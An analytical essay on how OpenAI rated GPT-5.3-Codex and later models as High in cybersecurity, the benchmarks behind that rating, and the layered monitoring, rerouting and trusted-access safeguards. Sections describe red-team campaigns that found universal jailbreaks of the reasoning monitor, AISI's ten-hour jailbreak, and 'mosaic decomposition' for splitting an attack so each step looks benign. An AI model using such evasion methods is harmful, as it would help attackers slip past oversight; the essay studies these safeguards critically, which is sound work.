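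Both observations can be accurate if CyScenarioBench is harder. Irregular may also not have gotten the most out of the model, since it stopped each run after 1,000 tool calls. In an earlier report on GPT-5.2-Codex, Irregular had warned that finding the upper limit of that model's performance on the benchmark might require different supporting software and prompting.

Later models make the disagreement between the tests more puzzling. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which followed about a month after GPT-5.3-Codex, solved five of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, with an average success rate of 11%. GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved one. But OpenAI found GPT-5.4 Thinking slightly weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex on both CVE-Bench and Cyber Range, where it passed 11 of the 15 scenarios. Between February and March, then, attacking ability fell slightly as measured by OpenAI's tests but rose sharply as measured by CyScenarioBench.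 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 then solved more of the challenges than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success.

### New flaws found by the US government's testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models, had access to GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. Its security specialists ran their own automated tests on the model and used it to look for flaws in real software. OpenAI reports that they found previously unknown bugs in open-source and closed-source programs, and that CAISI was to tell the software's makers first so they could prepare fixes.

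CAISI also observed that the model kept producing new results after more than 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and tens of hours of analysis. Irregular's tests, which were limited to 1,000 tool calls, would not have shown this. A tester who stops early may think a model is stuck when a patient attacker with a larger budget could still make progress with it.

This is the only evidence in the system card about unknown flaws in real software, but OpenAI published little of it. OpenAI did not say how many bugs were found, how serious they were, whether the model built working exploits, or how much the specialists guided it. The amount of guidance matters most. Andrew MacPherson had already found unknown flaws in React by leading GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model below High, through the investigation. If CAISI's specialists did the same, their finding adds little to his.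 If the model found exploitable bugs on its own, the result would come close to OpenAI's definition of High.

### From three passes to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI says that passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for High. Three passes are stronger evidence that a model is High if few models below High would also pass. Suppose a new model has an estimated 10% chance of being High before testing, and every High model passes. Three passes would raise that chance to about 18% if half of the models below High would also pass, and to about 53% if only one in ten would. OpenAI published nothing from which to estimate this false-alarm rate, and no earlier model had passed all three tests, so there was no track record to consult.

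The evidence also differs for the two ways a model can be High. It gives very little support for the first, automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Cyber Range contained no hardened target, and the model failed the scenario closest to one. The model evaded defences in about half of Irregular's runs and completed none of the CyScenarioBench attacks.

There is stronger evidence that the model reaches High in the second way, by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It was trained to find vulnerabilities, solved Binary Exploitation without help and found new bugs for CAISI. CVE-Bench is weaker evidence because its web flaws are fairly simple. In the launch post, OpenAI said only that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could automate attacks from end to end, which is the first way. In the system card, it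 said it lacked such evidence that the model reached the High threshold at all. I doubt that OpenAI intended a distinction, but the launch post's narrower wording fits the evidence better.

OpenAI did rule out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in AI self-improvement, another category its framework tracks, where High means matching a capable mid-career research engineer. One of the tests in that category consists of 20 problems that had each held up a team at OpenAI for more than a day. The best score OpenAI had recorded on it by the time of GPT-5.4 Thinking was 8.33%. A low score on a test that hard is informative. In cybersecurity, once a model had passed the three standard tests, the only harder one was Irregular's, which OpenAI did not treat as decisive. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" High capability in cybersecurity therefore reflects the limits of its tests as much as the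 model's ability.

### Why it made sense to act anyway

None of this makes the decision to apply the safeguards wrong. Needless safeguards do harm, mainly by obstructing legitimate security work, but releasing a High model without them could do far more. If that release would be a hundred times as bad as applying safeguards needlessly, and the safeguards work, then applying them is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds 1%. A ratio of a hundred does not seem too high given the scale of harm that the framework covers. The chance was above 1% on any reading of the February results.

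There was also good reason to think the tests understated what the model could do. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later used 291 hacking tasks to measure models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that it completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Testing only with the smaller budget would have understated its horizon by a factor of more than three.

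The speed of progress is a more general reason to start building safeguards before there is proof that a model is High. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November estimate had been eight months. At the faster rate, task length grows by more than half in three months. OpenAI describes its safeguards as the product of months of work, so a company that waited for proof before starting would probably have a High model before its safeguards were ready. AISI adds that its figures do not show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems, and the High rating is uncertain for the same reason.

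An experiment from January suggests that even the ratings below High may have been too low. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) set AI agents to build exploits in six scenarios. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had placed below High, solved all six, and the agents together produced more than 40 distinct exploits. Heelan concludes that a group's ability to break into networks may soon depend on how many tokens it can afford rather than how many hackers it employs. This is close to what OpenAI means by removing a bottleneck to scaling cyber operations. Building exploits takes scarce skill, though it is only part of what High requires. Heelan admits that nothing is certain but argues for preparing for this shift anyway, even if the effort turns out to be wasted.

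### What the rating overstates

Irregular described High as "a conservative deployment posture" that the indicative thresholds may trigger, which fairly describes what OpenAI did. Irregular tested the models on either side of the change in rating and found them much alike. The best evidence that something important changed between December and February is a handful of Cyber Range scenarios, though a security manager who hears that GPT-5.3-Codex is the first High model will naturally suppose that something did.

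This is also a problem for the argument from precaution, which applies almost as well to GPT-5.2-Codex. That model missed the threshold on CVE-Bench by a margin that chance could explain. If OpenAI's principle is to apply the safeguards whenever it can't confidently rule out High, a few failed attempts at web applications were little reason for confidence in December. Irregular's finding that GPT-5.2-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench was a better reason, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing either, and in February OpenAI did not consider that enough.

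OpenAI may have had a practical reason not to rate GPT-5.2-Codex High. In December and January it was still testing a system that monitors conversations, a central part of the new safeguards, and a High rating would have required it to hold the model back until the safeguards were ready. The published documents don't indicate that this influenced the rating, and missing the threshold is enough to explain it on paper. But OpenAI set the thresholds, kept them secret and had a product waiting, so outsiders have only its word that the evidence justified where it set them.

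I think OpenAI was right to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High and would have been right to do so seven weeks earlier. The problem is that the same label covers a model that has shown a dangerous ability and one whose tests can no longer rule that ability out. This happened again with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI treated as High because it had passed the same three tests, while writing that it could not be certain the model had the capabilities that define High. By then a model had solved five of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none, but both had the same rating.

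## The safeguards released with GPT-5.3-Codex

Anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan could use GPT-5.3-Codex for ordinary programming from the day it came out, and the High rating probably changed little for most of them. Under the new rules, if a user's work looked like hacking, OpenAI could send their requests to an older model, ask them to prove their identity, or suspend their account. OpenAI also withheld the model from its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

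OpenAI described the safeguards in the system card, which summarises a longer internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group had the full report when it found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI kept that report private because some of its details could help attackers, so outsiders have to judge the safeguards from the summary.

### Long campaigns and single requests

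OpenAI designed the safeguards mainly against what it calls frontier cyber operations. These are sustained campaigns in which a well-organised group combines many skills to spy on its targets, extort money from them or disrupt them on a large scale. Such a group often builds its own tools and changes its methods as defenders react. AI could reduce the labour, time or money such a campaign takes.

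OpenAI distinguishes these campaigns from "conventional cyber abuse", such as phishing, simple malware and opportunistic ransomware. Its usage policies also forbid such abuse, but the High safeguards, like the Preparedness Framework, concern only severe harm.

According to the system card, the danger is best assessed across whole campaigns rather than single actions. That makes sense, because listing the machines on a network looks the same whether a technician or a spy does it. But whole campaigns are hard for safeguards to detect, because a model answers one request at a time and an attacker can divide a campaign among many conversations and accounts.

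OpenAI sorts requests into three classes, which it uses to train the model and to decide which accounts to examine more closely. The examples in this table are invented.

| Class | What it covers | Illustration | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual-use | Educational or legitimate security work that could still help an attacker a little | A student asks why a login form is unsafe and how to fix it | Full help |
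| High-risk dual-use | Complex exploitation, automated searches for vulnerabilities, large-scale scanning | A hospital's security team asks the model to search its records software for unknown flaws | As much help as possible without the high-risk details |
| Harmful action | Unauthorized or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as stealing data | Someone asks the model to break into a competitor's server and copy the customer list | Refusal, or an answer that steers away from the harm |

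OpenAI is inconsistent about how the model handles dual-use requests. It writes in one passage of the system card that the model is trained to complete them, and in another that the model withholds high-risk dual-use information. It also says that logged-in users have the advanced cyber capabilities by default. Perhaps the training makes the model more cautious but does not always stop it from giving such help, which would leave the remaining cases to the other safeguards.

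Whether a request falls in the second or third class often depends on permission, which the model usually cannot check. OpenAI says it does not rely on training alone because context is important.

### What happens to a request

The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI tested the model on real and synthetic conversations, chosen to include difficult cases. GPT-5.3-Codex followed the company's cyber policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.1 Thinking, but slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI accepted the slightly lower rate because the new model was more helpful with legitimate security work.

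OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports that, on difficult cases taken from real use, GPT-5.1 Thinking avoided unsafe answers 86.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 96.6%. If the February tests were similar, GPT-5.3-Codex scored somewhere in between and gave an unsafe answer to at least one difficult request in thirty, which is too many for refusals to be the only protection.

The second safeguard is an automatic two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks only whether text concerns cybersecurity. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such text, so up to 10% may never reach the second stage. The classifier probably misses a smaller share of dangerous requests, since they tend to be more obviously about hacking, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for them.

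The second stage is a reasoning monitor, a language model that decides which of the three classes, if any, the text belongs to. It resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a model OpenAI released for sorting content according to a written policy. The monitor covers the user's prompts, GPT-5.3-Codex's answers and its commands to tools. OpenAI had used the same two-stage design for ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology.

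In the system card, OpenAI describes the monitor as a way to "monitor and block" unsafe content. But at launch, Codex users were most likely to notice rerouting. According to OpenAI's launch post, some requests with "elevated cyber risk" might go automatically to GPT-5.2, which the company had rated below High.

GPT-5.2 was an odd choice of safe alternative, because it had matched or beaten GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's self-contained hacking tasks and had built working exploits in Heelan's experiment. However, it scored lower on all three of OpenAI's own tests, with a wide gap on Cyber Range, where success depends on sustaining a long attack. Rerouting therefore probably did most to hinder the long campaigns in OpenAI's threat model. It might have been less of an obstacle to someone who needed just one working exploit, though GPT-5.2 was also slightly more likely to refuse.

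The third safeguard applies to the account. OpenAI counts strikes against each user and adds up the risk over time. Sessions that the monitor flags get further automated analysis, and a person reviews some high-risk cases. After considering the potential harm and the user's apparent intent, OpenAI can issue a warning, withdraw the advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It does not publish how many strikes lead to which penalty.

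This is the only layer that covers anything like a campaign. It is, in OpenAI's words, "a relatively coarse-grained tool", since a professional tester may be flagged as often as a criminal. Users who often need high-risk dual-use help must therefore verify their identity through a separate programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

### The delayed API

OpenAI promised API access "soon" but did not offer it at launch. According to Goldman, OpenAI delayed full API access because it would let people automate the model at scale. An API also makes it harder to know who is using the model, because OpenAI's customer may be a company with thousands of users of its own.

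OpenAI planned to let such companies attach a safety identifier to each user's requests in the eventual API release. OpenAI could then act against one person without cutting off the product's other users. The identifier was optional, so this protection depended on the companies' cooperation.

The delay kept the model within OpenAI's own apps only briefly. On 9 February, four days after the release, Altman announced that it was coming to the programming tools Cursor, GitHub and VS Code, in a post quoted in thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The delay also limited the scale of use more than the model's autonomy. The same article quotes an early tester who had left the model working in Codex for more than eight hours at a time.

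### How often the monitor was wrong

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on examples that security experts had labelled by hand. The monitor had to separate harmful and high-risk dual-use content, together called "high-risk" here, from everything else. OpenAI measured its recall (the share of high-risk items it caught) and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct).

| Content | Recall | Precision | Caught per 1,000 high-risk items | Missed | False alarms |
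|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 778 | 222 | about 1,320 |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 888 | 112 | about 2,800 |

The last three columns are calculated from the percentages. If the monitor catches 778 of 1,000 high-risk prompts and these make up 37.1% of its alarms, it raised about 2,100 alarms, of which about 1,320 were false. A human reviewer would have to read nearly three flagged prompts, or about four flagged responses, to find one that was correctly flagged.

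The monitor can detect a dangerous exchange from either the prompt or the response. It would miss both about 2.5% of the time (0.222 × 0.112) if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a user who disguises a request well will often get an answer that looks harmless too.

None of these rates can be applied to live traffic. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high and low risk. Recall should be higher on requests from people who don't hide what they want, but it could be lower against an attacker with a new method.

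Precision also depends on how rare high-risk requests are. Suppose 1,000 out of a million cybersecurity prompts are high-risk and the monitor catches 778 of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and its precision is 7%. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 and its precision is 44%. OpenAI published neither the share of high-risk requests in its traffic nor the rate at which the monitor wrongly flags other requests.

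OpenAI says it tuned its monitoring for high recall and accepted that this would sometimes interfere with low-risk work. That seems the right priority for a model that might have High cybersecurity capability. But the monitor missed more than a fifth of the difficult prompts. A stricter setting that caught more of them would normally also raise more false alarms.

### Users flagged by mistake

When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it warned that while it was calibrating its safeguards, they might affect developers and security professionals. Users who thought the system had misclassified them could report this with a command in Codex or apply for trusted access.

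Complaints began within days. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how a Pro subscriber noticed on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. They later added that this had happened again, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI. A bug may have caused some of that month's mistaken flags.

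*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects further complaints from the public GitHub page where Codex users report problems. One user was flagged in April while tidying up the interface of their own program, which had nothing to do with security. Another was flagged while preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a third while working on a video-download tool that used their own login cookies. OpenAI staff replied to the first report that it would "help us tune our classifier".

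These are users' own accounts, and people doing suspicious work have a reason to describe it as innocent. The reports also don't show how common the mistakes were. Still, the log in *Ask HN* is direct evidence that GPT-5.2 was answering a user who had chosen the newer model, and the reply on GitHub treats the April complaint as a genuine error.

Unlike a refusal, rerouting can mislead users, who may trust a weaker model's work because they don't know they were switched to it. A security tester might conclude that a system has no flaws when the stronger model would have found one. A user who is refused knows that something has gone wrong and can complain or use another tool.

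OpenAI stopped rerouting for cybersecurity with GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on 5 March. The company wrote in that model's system card that GPT-5.3-Codex had relied on "user-level signals" to find suspicious usage. This may be why some people's harmless requests went to the weaker model, since rerouting was based on their accounts as well as the request.

OpenAI stopped rerouting and began to block individual messages for customers whose data it had agreed not to store, unless the user had joined Trusted Access for Cyber. For other customers, it continued to monitor usage and acted afterwards against accounts that it judged malicious. The change made the safeguards easier for honest users to understand, but an attacker whose messages are not blocked may get an answer before OpenAI acts against the account.

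Mistaken flags continued after the change, as in the three April cases in Vaughan's article, and OpenAI's later rules still allow for such errors. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that a user who makes many risky requests may temporarily face extra checks on every request, including those unrelated to security.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which sets out rules for API customers using later models, says the system may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work. If a company has not supplied safety identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. The suspension usually lasts seven days, but customers can ask for access sooner. An appeal is hard to write for someone who does not know what they did, as a user complained on OpenAI's forum in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*.

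### Attempts to defeat the monitor

OpenAI tested how easily a determined attacker could evade the reasoning monitor. Red-teamers, who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, spent 3,526 hours on the monitor in two separate campaigns.

In the first campaign, the testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI gave them six forbidden requests and counted a jailbreak as complete if it consistently worked on all six, and as partial if it worked on at least four. After 1,375 hours, they had made 21 submissions, including 6 complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones.

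In the second campaign, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for individual cases where the monitor failed to block content it should have blocked. They submitted 279 reports. OpenAI counted a report only if two expert labellers agreed with it, and the labellers confirmed 132 misses.

On average, a complete universal jailbreak took 229 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work, and a confirmed miss took about 16 hours. OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed strengthening but that bypassing it took "a high level of effort". The 229-hour average is misleading, however, because, as OpenAI observed, more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none. The threat model concerns skilled groups that run long campaigns, and even six weeks would be a short time for them.

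The testers attacked a slightly different system from the one OpenAI released. They used GPT-5.2 Thinking in December and GPT-5.2-Codex in January, and OpenAI changed the monitor's settings and content policy during the testing. OpenAI thinks the newer model would probably not have changed the results much. The monitor in the tests also blocked whatever it recognised as high-risk, which is stricter than the rerouting Codex users experienced in February. A jailbreak that got past the blocking monitor would presumably have avoided rerouting as well.

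The UK's AISI ran its own test on a model with the monitor in blocking mode. Its testers needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which scored 0.778 pass@200 on a set of forbidden cyber requests from OpenAI. This means that, with up to 200 tries at each request, the jailbreak produced at least one forbidden answer for about 78% of them. (That the monitor's recall on prompts is also 77.8% appears to be a coincidence.)

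If all the requests were equally hard, a success rate of 0.75% per try would produce that score over 200 tries, and an attacker would need about 130 tries on average for each forbidden answer. The failed tries would give OpenAI many chances to notice the account. But some requests may have succeeded within a few tries, and the system card does not include the success rate for a single try.

thezvi took the result as a sign that OpenAI was "way behind" on defending against more elaborate attacks, given how little work this one had taken. He also argued that a contest which turns up six complete jailbreaks implies that many more exist. That is a reasonable inference. Had there been only a few to find, the testers would have been unlikely to come across six in a single campaign, unless several of the six were variants of the same idea, which OpenAI does not say.

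### Why OpenAI judged the risk "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI knew of these results when it released the model. It said it would fix the six jailbreaks but called them "not blocking", meaning they were no reason to delay. It acknowledged that people might find others after the release, but gave three main reasons for judging the risk sufficiently minimized.

OpenAI's first reason was that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find. This is probably true for amateurs, since the less skilled testers found none, but doubtful for a skilled team, since AISI developed one in ten hours. The task did not clearly become harder with later models. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. AISI's testers had more experience by then, but a persistent attacker would gain experience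 too.

The second reason was that people who did jailbreak the model would still face detection and enforcement through the monitoring systems. But the testers had defeated the monitor, whose flags start the closer analysis of an account, so this argument is weaker than it would be if they had defeated only the model's refusals. A jailbreak that works on the monitor also weakens account enforcement. Enforcement could still catch some attackers, because their failed attempts can still raise flags and OpenAI's investigators also follow leads from threat intelligence. Yet the layers are less independent than OpenAI's phrase "multilayered defense system" suggests.

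OpenAI's third reason was that it could find and fix jailbreaks that became public, partly through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. This should work against methods that spread on social media, but it does little to stop a criminal or state group that finds its own method and keeps it secret.

OpenAI also listed the risks that remained. False alarms could delay the discovery of malicious users. A bad actor might get through the vetting for trusted access, the company that checks identities might make a mistake, or a banned user might return under another name. Experts might disagree about borderline content. thezvi objected that such disagreement matters less than dangerous content that all the experts overlook, which a capable model might find by itself.

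The remaining risk most relevant to the threat model is what OpenAI calls "mosaic decomposition," which it describes as under-studied. An attacker splits a campaign into small steps that each look like low-risk dual-use work, and gets full help with every step. The attacker needs no jailbreak, because the model and the monitor are both working as OpenAI intended. OpenAI reported no test of this, although it had concluded that the danger comes from whole campaigns.

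The published results support a weaker claim than OpenAI's. They indicate that the safeguards would probably stop or expose most careless and unskilled users and slow skilled ones somewhat. They do not show that the safeguards would stop the organised groups in the threat model, and AISI's result is evidence that they would not. The system card sets no target for recall or for hours of resistance, so outsiders cannot tell what result OpenAI would have considered insufficient.

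A better argument for the release is that GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached the High level. The test results left so much doubt about this that safeguards that let some misuse through are easier to accept. But OpenAI could not make this argument in its Safeguards Report without undoing its precaution of treating the model as High.

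## Trusted Access for Cyber and its later versions

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people whose legitimate work can look like hacking, on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It had promised such a programme in December, when it was "still exploring the right boundary" between capabilities for everyone and those for a few, and had run an invitation-only pilot alongside GPT-5.2-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) invited anyone who did potentially high-risk security work to apply. Individuals could verify their identity on a ChatGPT web page, and businesses could ask their OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team. Researchers who wanted even more capable or permissive models could express interest in a separate programme, which stayed invitation-only.

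At first, only frequent users of the advanced cyber capabilities had to verify their identity, and they did so to keep access they already had. An attacker who needed those capabilities rarely, or who spread the work over several accounts, might never have had to verify.

OpenAI's system card lists the work the programme supports: penetration testing, red teaming, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, testing whether an attack can evade detection, reverse engineering malware, and cryptographic research. Intruders do most of these things too, so the rules depend on whether the work is authorized. Members may not steal data, create or release malware, or run destructive or unauthorized tests, even if they call it research. OpenAI can warn members who often ask for harmful actions and then remove their trusted access.

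OpenAI checked applicants' identities. Identity is easier to establish than permission, because a passport can show that an applicant is a real person but not that a client has agreed to let them attack its network.

At launch, OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Teams could not use the credits for GPT-5.3-Codex until its delayed API release. OpenAI also offered selected open-source projects free use of Aardvark, an agent that searches a project's code for vulnerabilities and proposes patches. Aardvark was in private beta in December and had already found previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It seems to have later become Codex Security, OpenAI's current code-scanning product.

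### A penetration tester under the rules

Suppose a hospital hired a tester to attack its patient portal in February 2026. She could use GPT-5.3-Codex without verifying her identity and ask it to look for flaws. After a few days of such requests, the monitor might flag her account, and OpenAI might route her requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model, and invite her to verify her identity. Once verified, she could return to GPT-5.3-Codex.

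She then notices that the portal connects to a server belonging to the hospital's billing supplier, and asks the model to break into it. This exceeds her authorization, so it breaks OpenAI's rules even if she has verified her identity. If she says openly that the server belongs to someone else, the model should refuse, and if she keeps asking she can lose her access. But the model doesn't have her contract, so if she describes the server as the hospital's, neither the model nor the monitor can easily detect that this is false.

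*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar sequence for a later model. A user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw in React. Without trusted access, the user gets a warning, or GPT-5.5 offers safer help such as a tool for finding affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asks it to use the exploit to run a harmless command on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, prepares the attack and tries it on a local test server.

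The user doesn't mention permission in either request, so GPT-5.5 may have refused a test that a contract allowed, and GPT-5.5-Cyber may have agreed to an unauthorized one. OpenAI relies on closer vetting of the customer and agreed limits on use to make up for the information the model lacks. With ordinary trusted access, the hospital's tester could reproduce a flaw in her own lab, but she would probably have to carry out the attack the hospital is paying for, on the portal itself, without the model's help.

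### High becomes the normal rating

On 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Some secondary accounts wrongly name GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, as the first. The rules for trusted access stayed the same, but they now affected people who used ChatGPT for all kinds of work as well as programmers using Codex.

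OpenAI also began to describe the rating with more confidence. On 14 April 2026, it wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that it had "classified" GPT-5.4 as High, without the caveat it had given in March. By August it was describing GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed as High" and below Critical.

Once its ordinary models were rated High, OpenAI needed another way to decide what to restrict. In April it argued that its existing safeguards were good enough for the broad release of current models, and that versions of them would probably be enough for stronger ones. It said that models it had deliberately made more permissive would need tighter control. It therefore began to offer a separate security version of its main model.

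The first of these models, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refused less often and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI initially gave access to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that these users might face limits on uses it could not observe, such as use by customers whose data it had agreed not to store.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The full version, released to trusted defenders on 22 June, was more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

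In May OpenAI named its wider cyberdefence effort Daybreak. It combines the company's models, trusted access and Codex Security. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open than Anthropic's tightly restricted approach to its Mythos model, though still gated. In June OpenAI also let security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products. Their customers could benefit from the model without going through OpenAI's vetting, but could not use it directly. By then OpenAI had also agreed trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

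### The government's request over GPT-5.6

OpenAI soon had to restrict an ordinary model as well. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices responsible for national cyber policy and for science and technology policy had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

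OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "at their request" and had told the government who was taking part. It added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback, but they could not share how the White House approved those customers.

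The restriction lasted about two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted it after testing by CAISI, the government body that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Until then, a defender could have passed all of OpenAI's own checks and still been unable to use the model. Unexplained feedback on a list of names does not fit OpenAI's statement in April that access should depend on "clear, objective criteria".

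### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI divided trusted access into two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. Daybreak Blue, which it recommends to most defenders, gave them GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offered specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also rated High but not Critical.

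OpenAI measured how often each model would answer advanced requests, such as those to chain exploits or bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol's training leads it to refuse such requests even when the filters are off. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, but OpenAI published no figure for that.

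GPT-5.6-Cyber answers more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't do better on every test. It beat Sol on ExploitGym but scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to its reports sometimes being shorter. On a harder exploit-writing test, Sol did best under the standard limit on the number of steps.

One of OpenAI's sample requests shows how much the Red tier depends on trust in the user. The request is for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Of the four configurations OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such a program could help a red team show a client what an intruder might take from a laptop, but it could also let a thief take over people's logged-in accounts.

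A model may go too far even when its user is honest. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It urged Daybreak customers to use a Codex mode that reviews actions requiring extra permissions before the model takes them.

The rules have changed again since August. This table summarises the tiers on the current help page from OpenAI:

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
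|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Businesses and other organisations only |
| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | The Blue models, plus newer ones including Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| Typical work | Code review and patching | Malware analysis and incident response | Penetration testing and exploit development |

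An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. The required settings disable passwords and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, and members must switch Daybreak on before it takes effect. They may test other people's systems only with explicit permission, and they may not pass their access on to customers.

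In August, OpenAI said that approved individuals could get either tier. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, the tier designed for penetration testing, although a few may have it as an exception. A tester who works alone and doesn't qualify as a business therefore can't apply.

Blue members also get no reduction in refusals on the newest models, including Astra, where they face standard safeguards. OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cyber features at launch (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

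### Whether restricting access helps defenders

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to repair their software. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argues that models developed around the world are making old security gaps easier to find and exploit, and that organisations must improve their defences before typical attackers have such tools.

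OpenAI's best example is a pair of previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. If everyone had been able to use the model then, an attacker might have found the flaws first.

The model also found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair them when it announced the result. Finding flaws early helps only if someone can fix them in time, and OpenAI wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

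In April, OpenAI said that Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities. In June, it said that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that an automatic process had counted more than 500,000 as fixed. The April figure is probably the better guide to the effect on security, because a finding can be much less serious than a critical vulnerability and OpenAI did not explain how the automatic count works.

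More detailed figures are available for Patch the Planet, a project in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits help open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or about 69%. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, but it does not mean that three-quarters of the flaws remained, because some findings may have been duplicates or false alarms and one patch can fix several flaws.

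These repairs show the benefit of giving defenders good tools. They are weaker evidence for restricting access, since much of the work used Codex Security and general models rather than the restricted ones. To test the case for restriction, OpenAI would have to report how many serious flaws defenders fixed with the restricted models before attackers had anything comparable.

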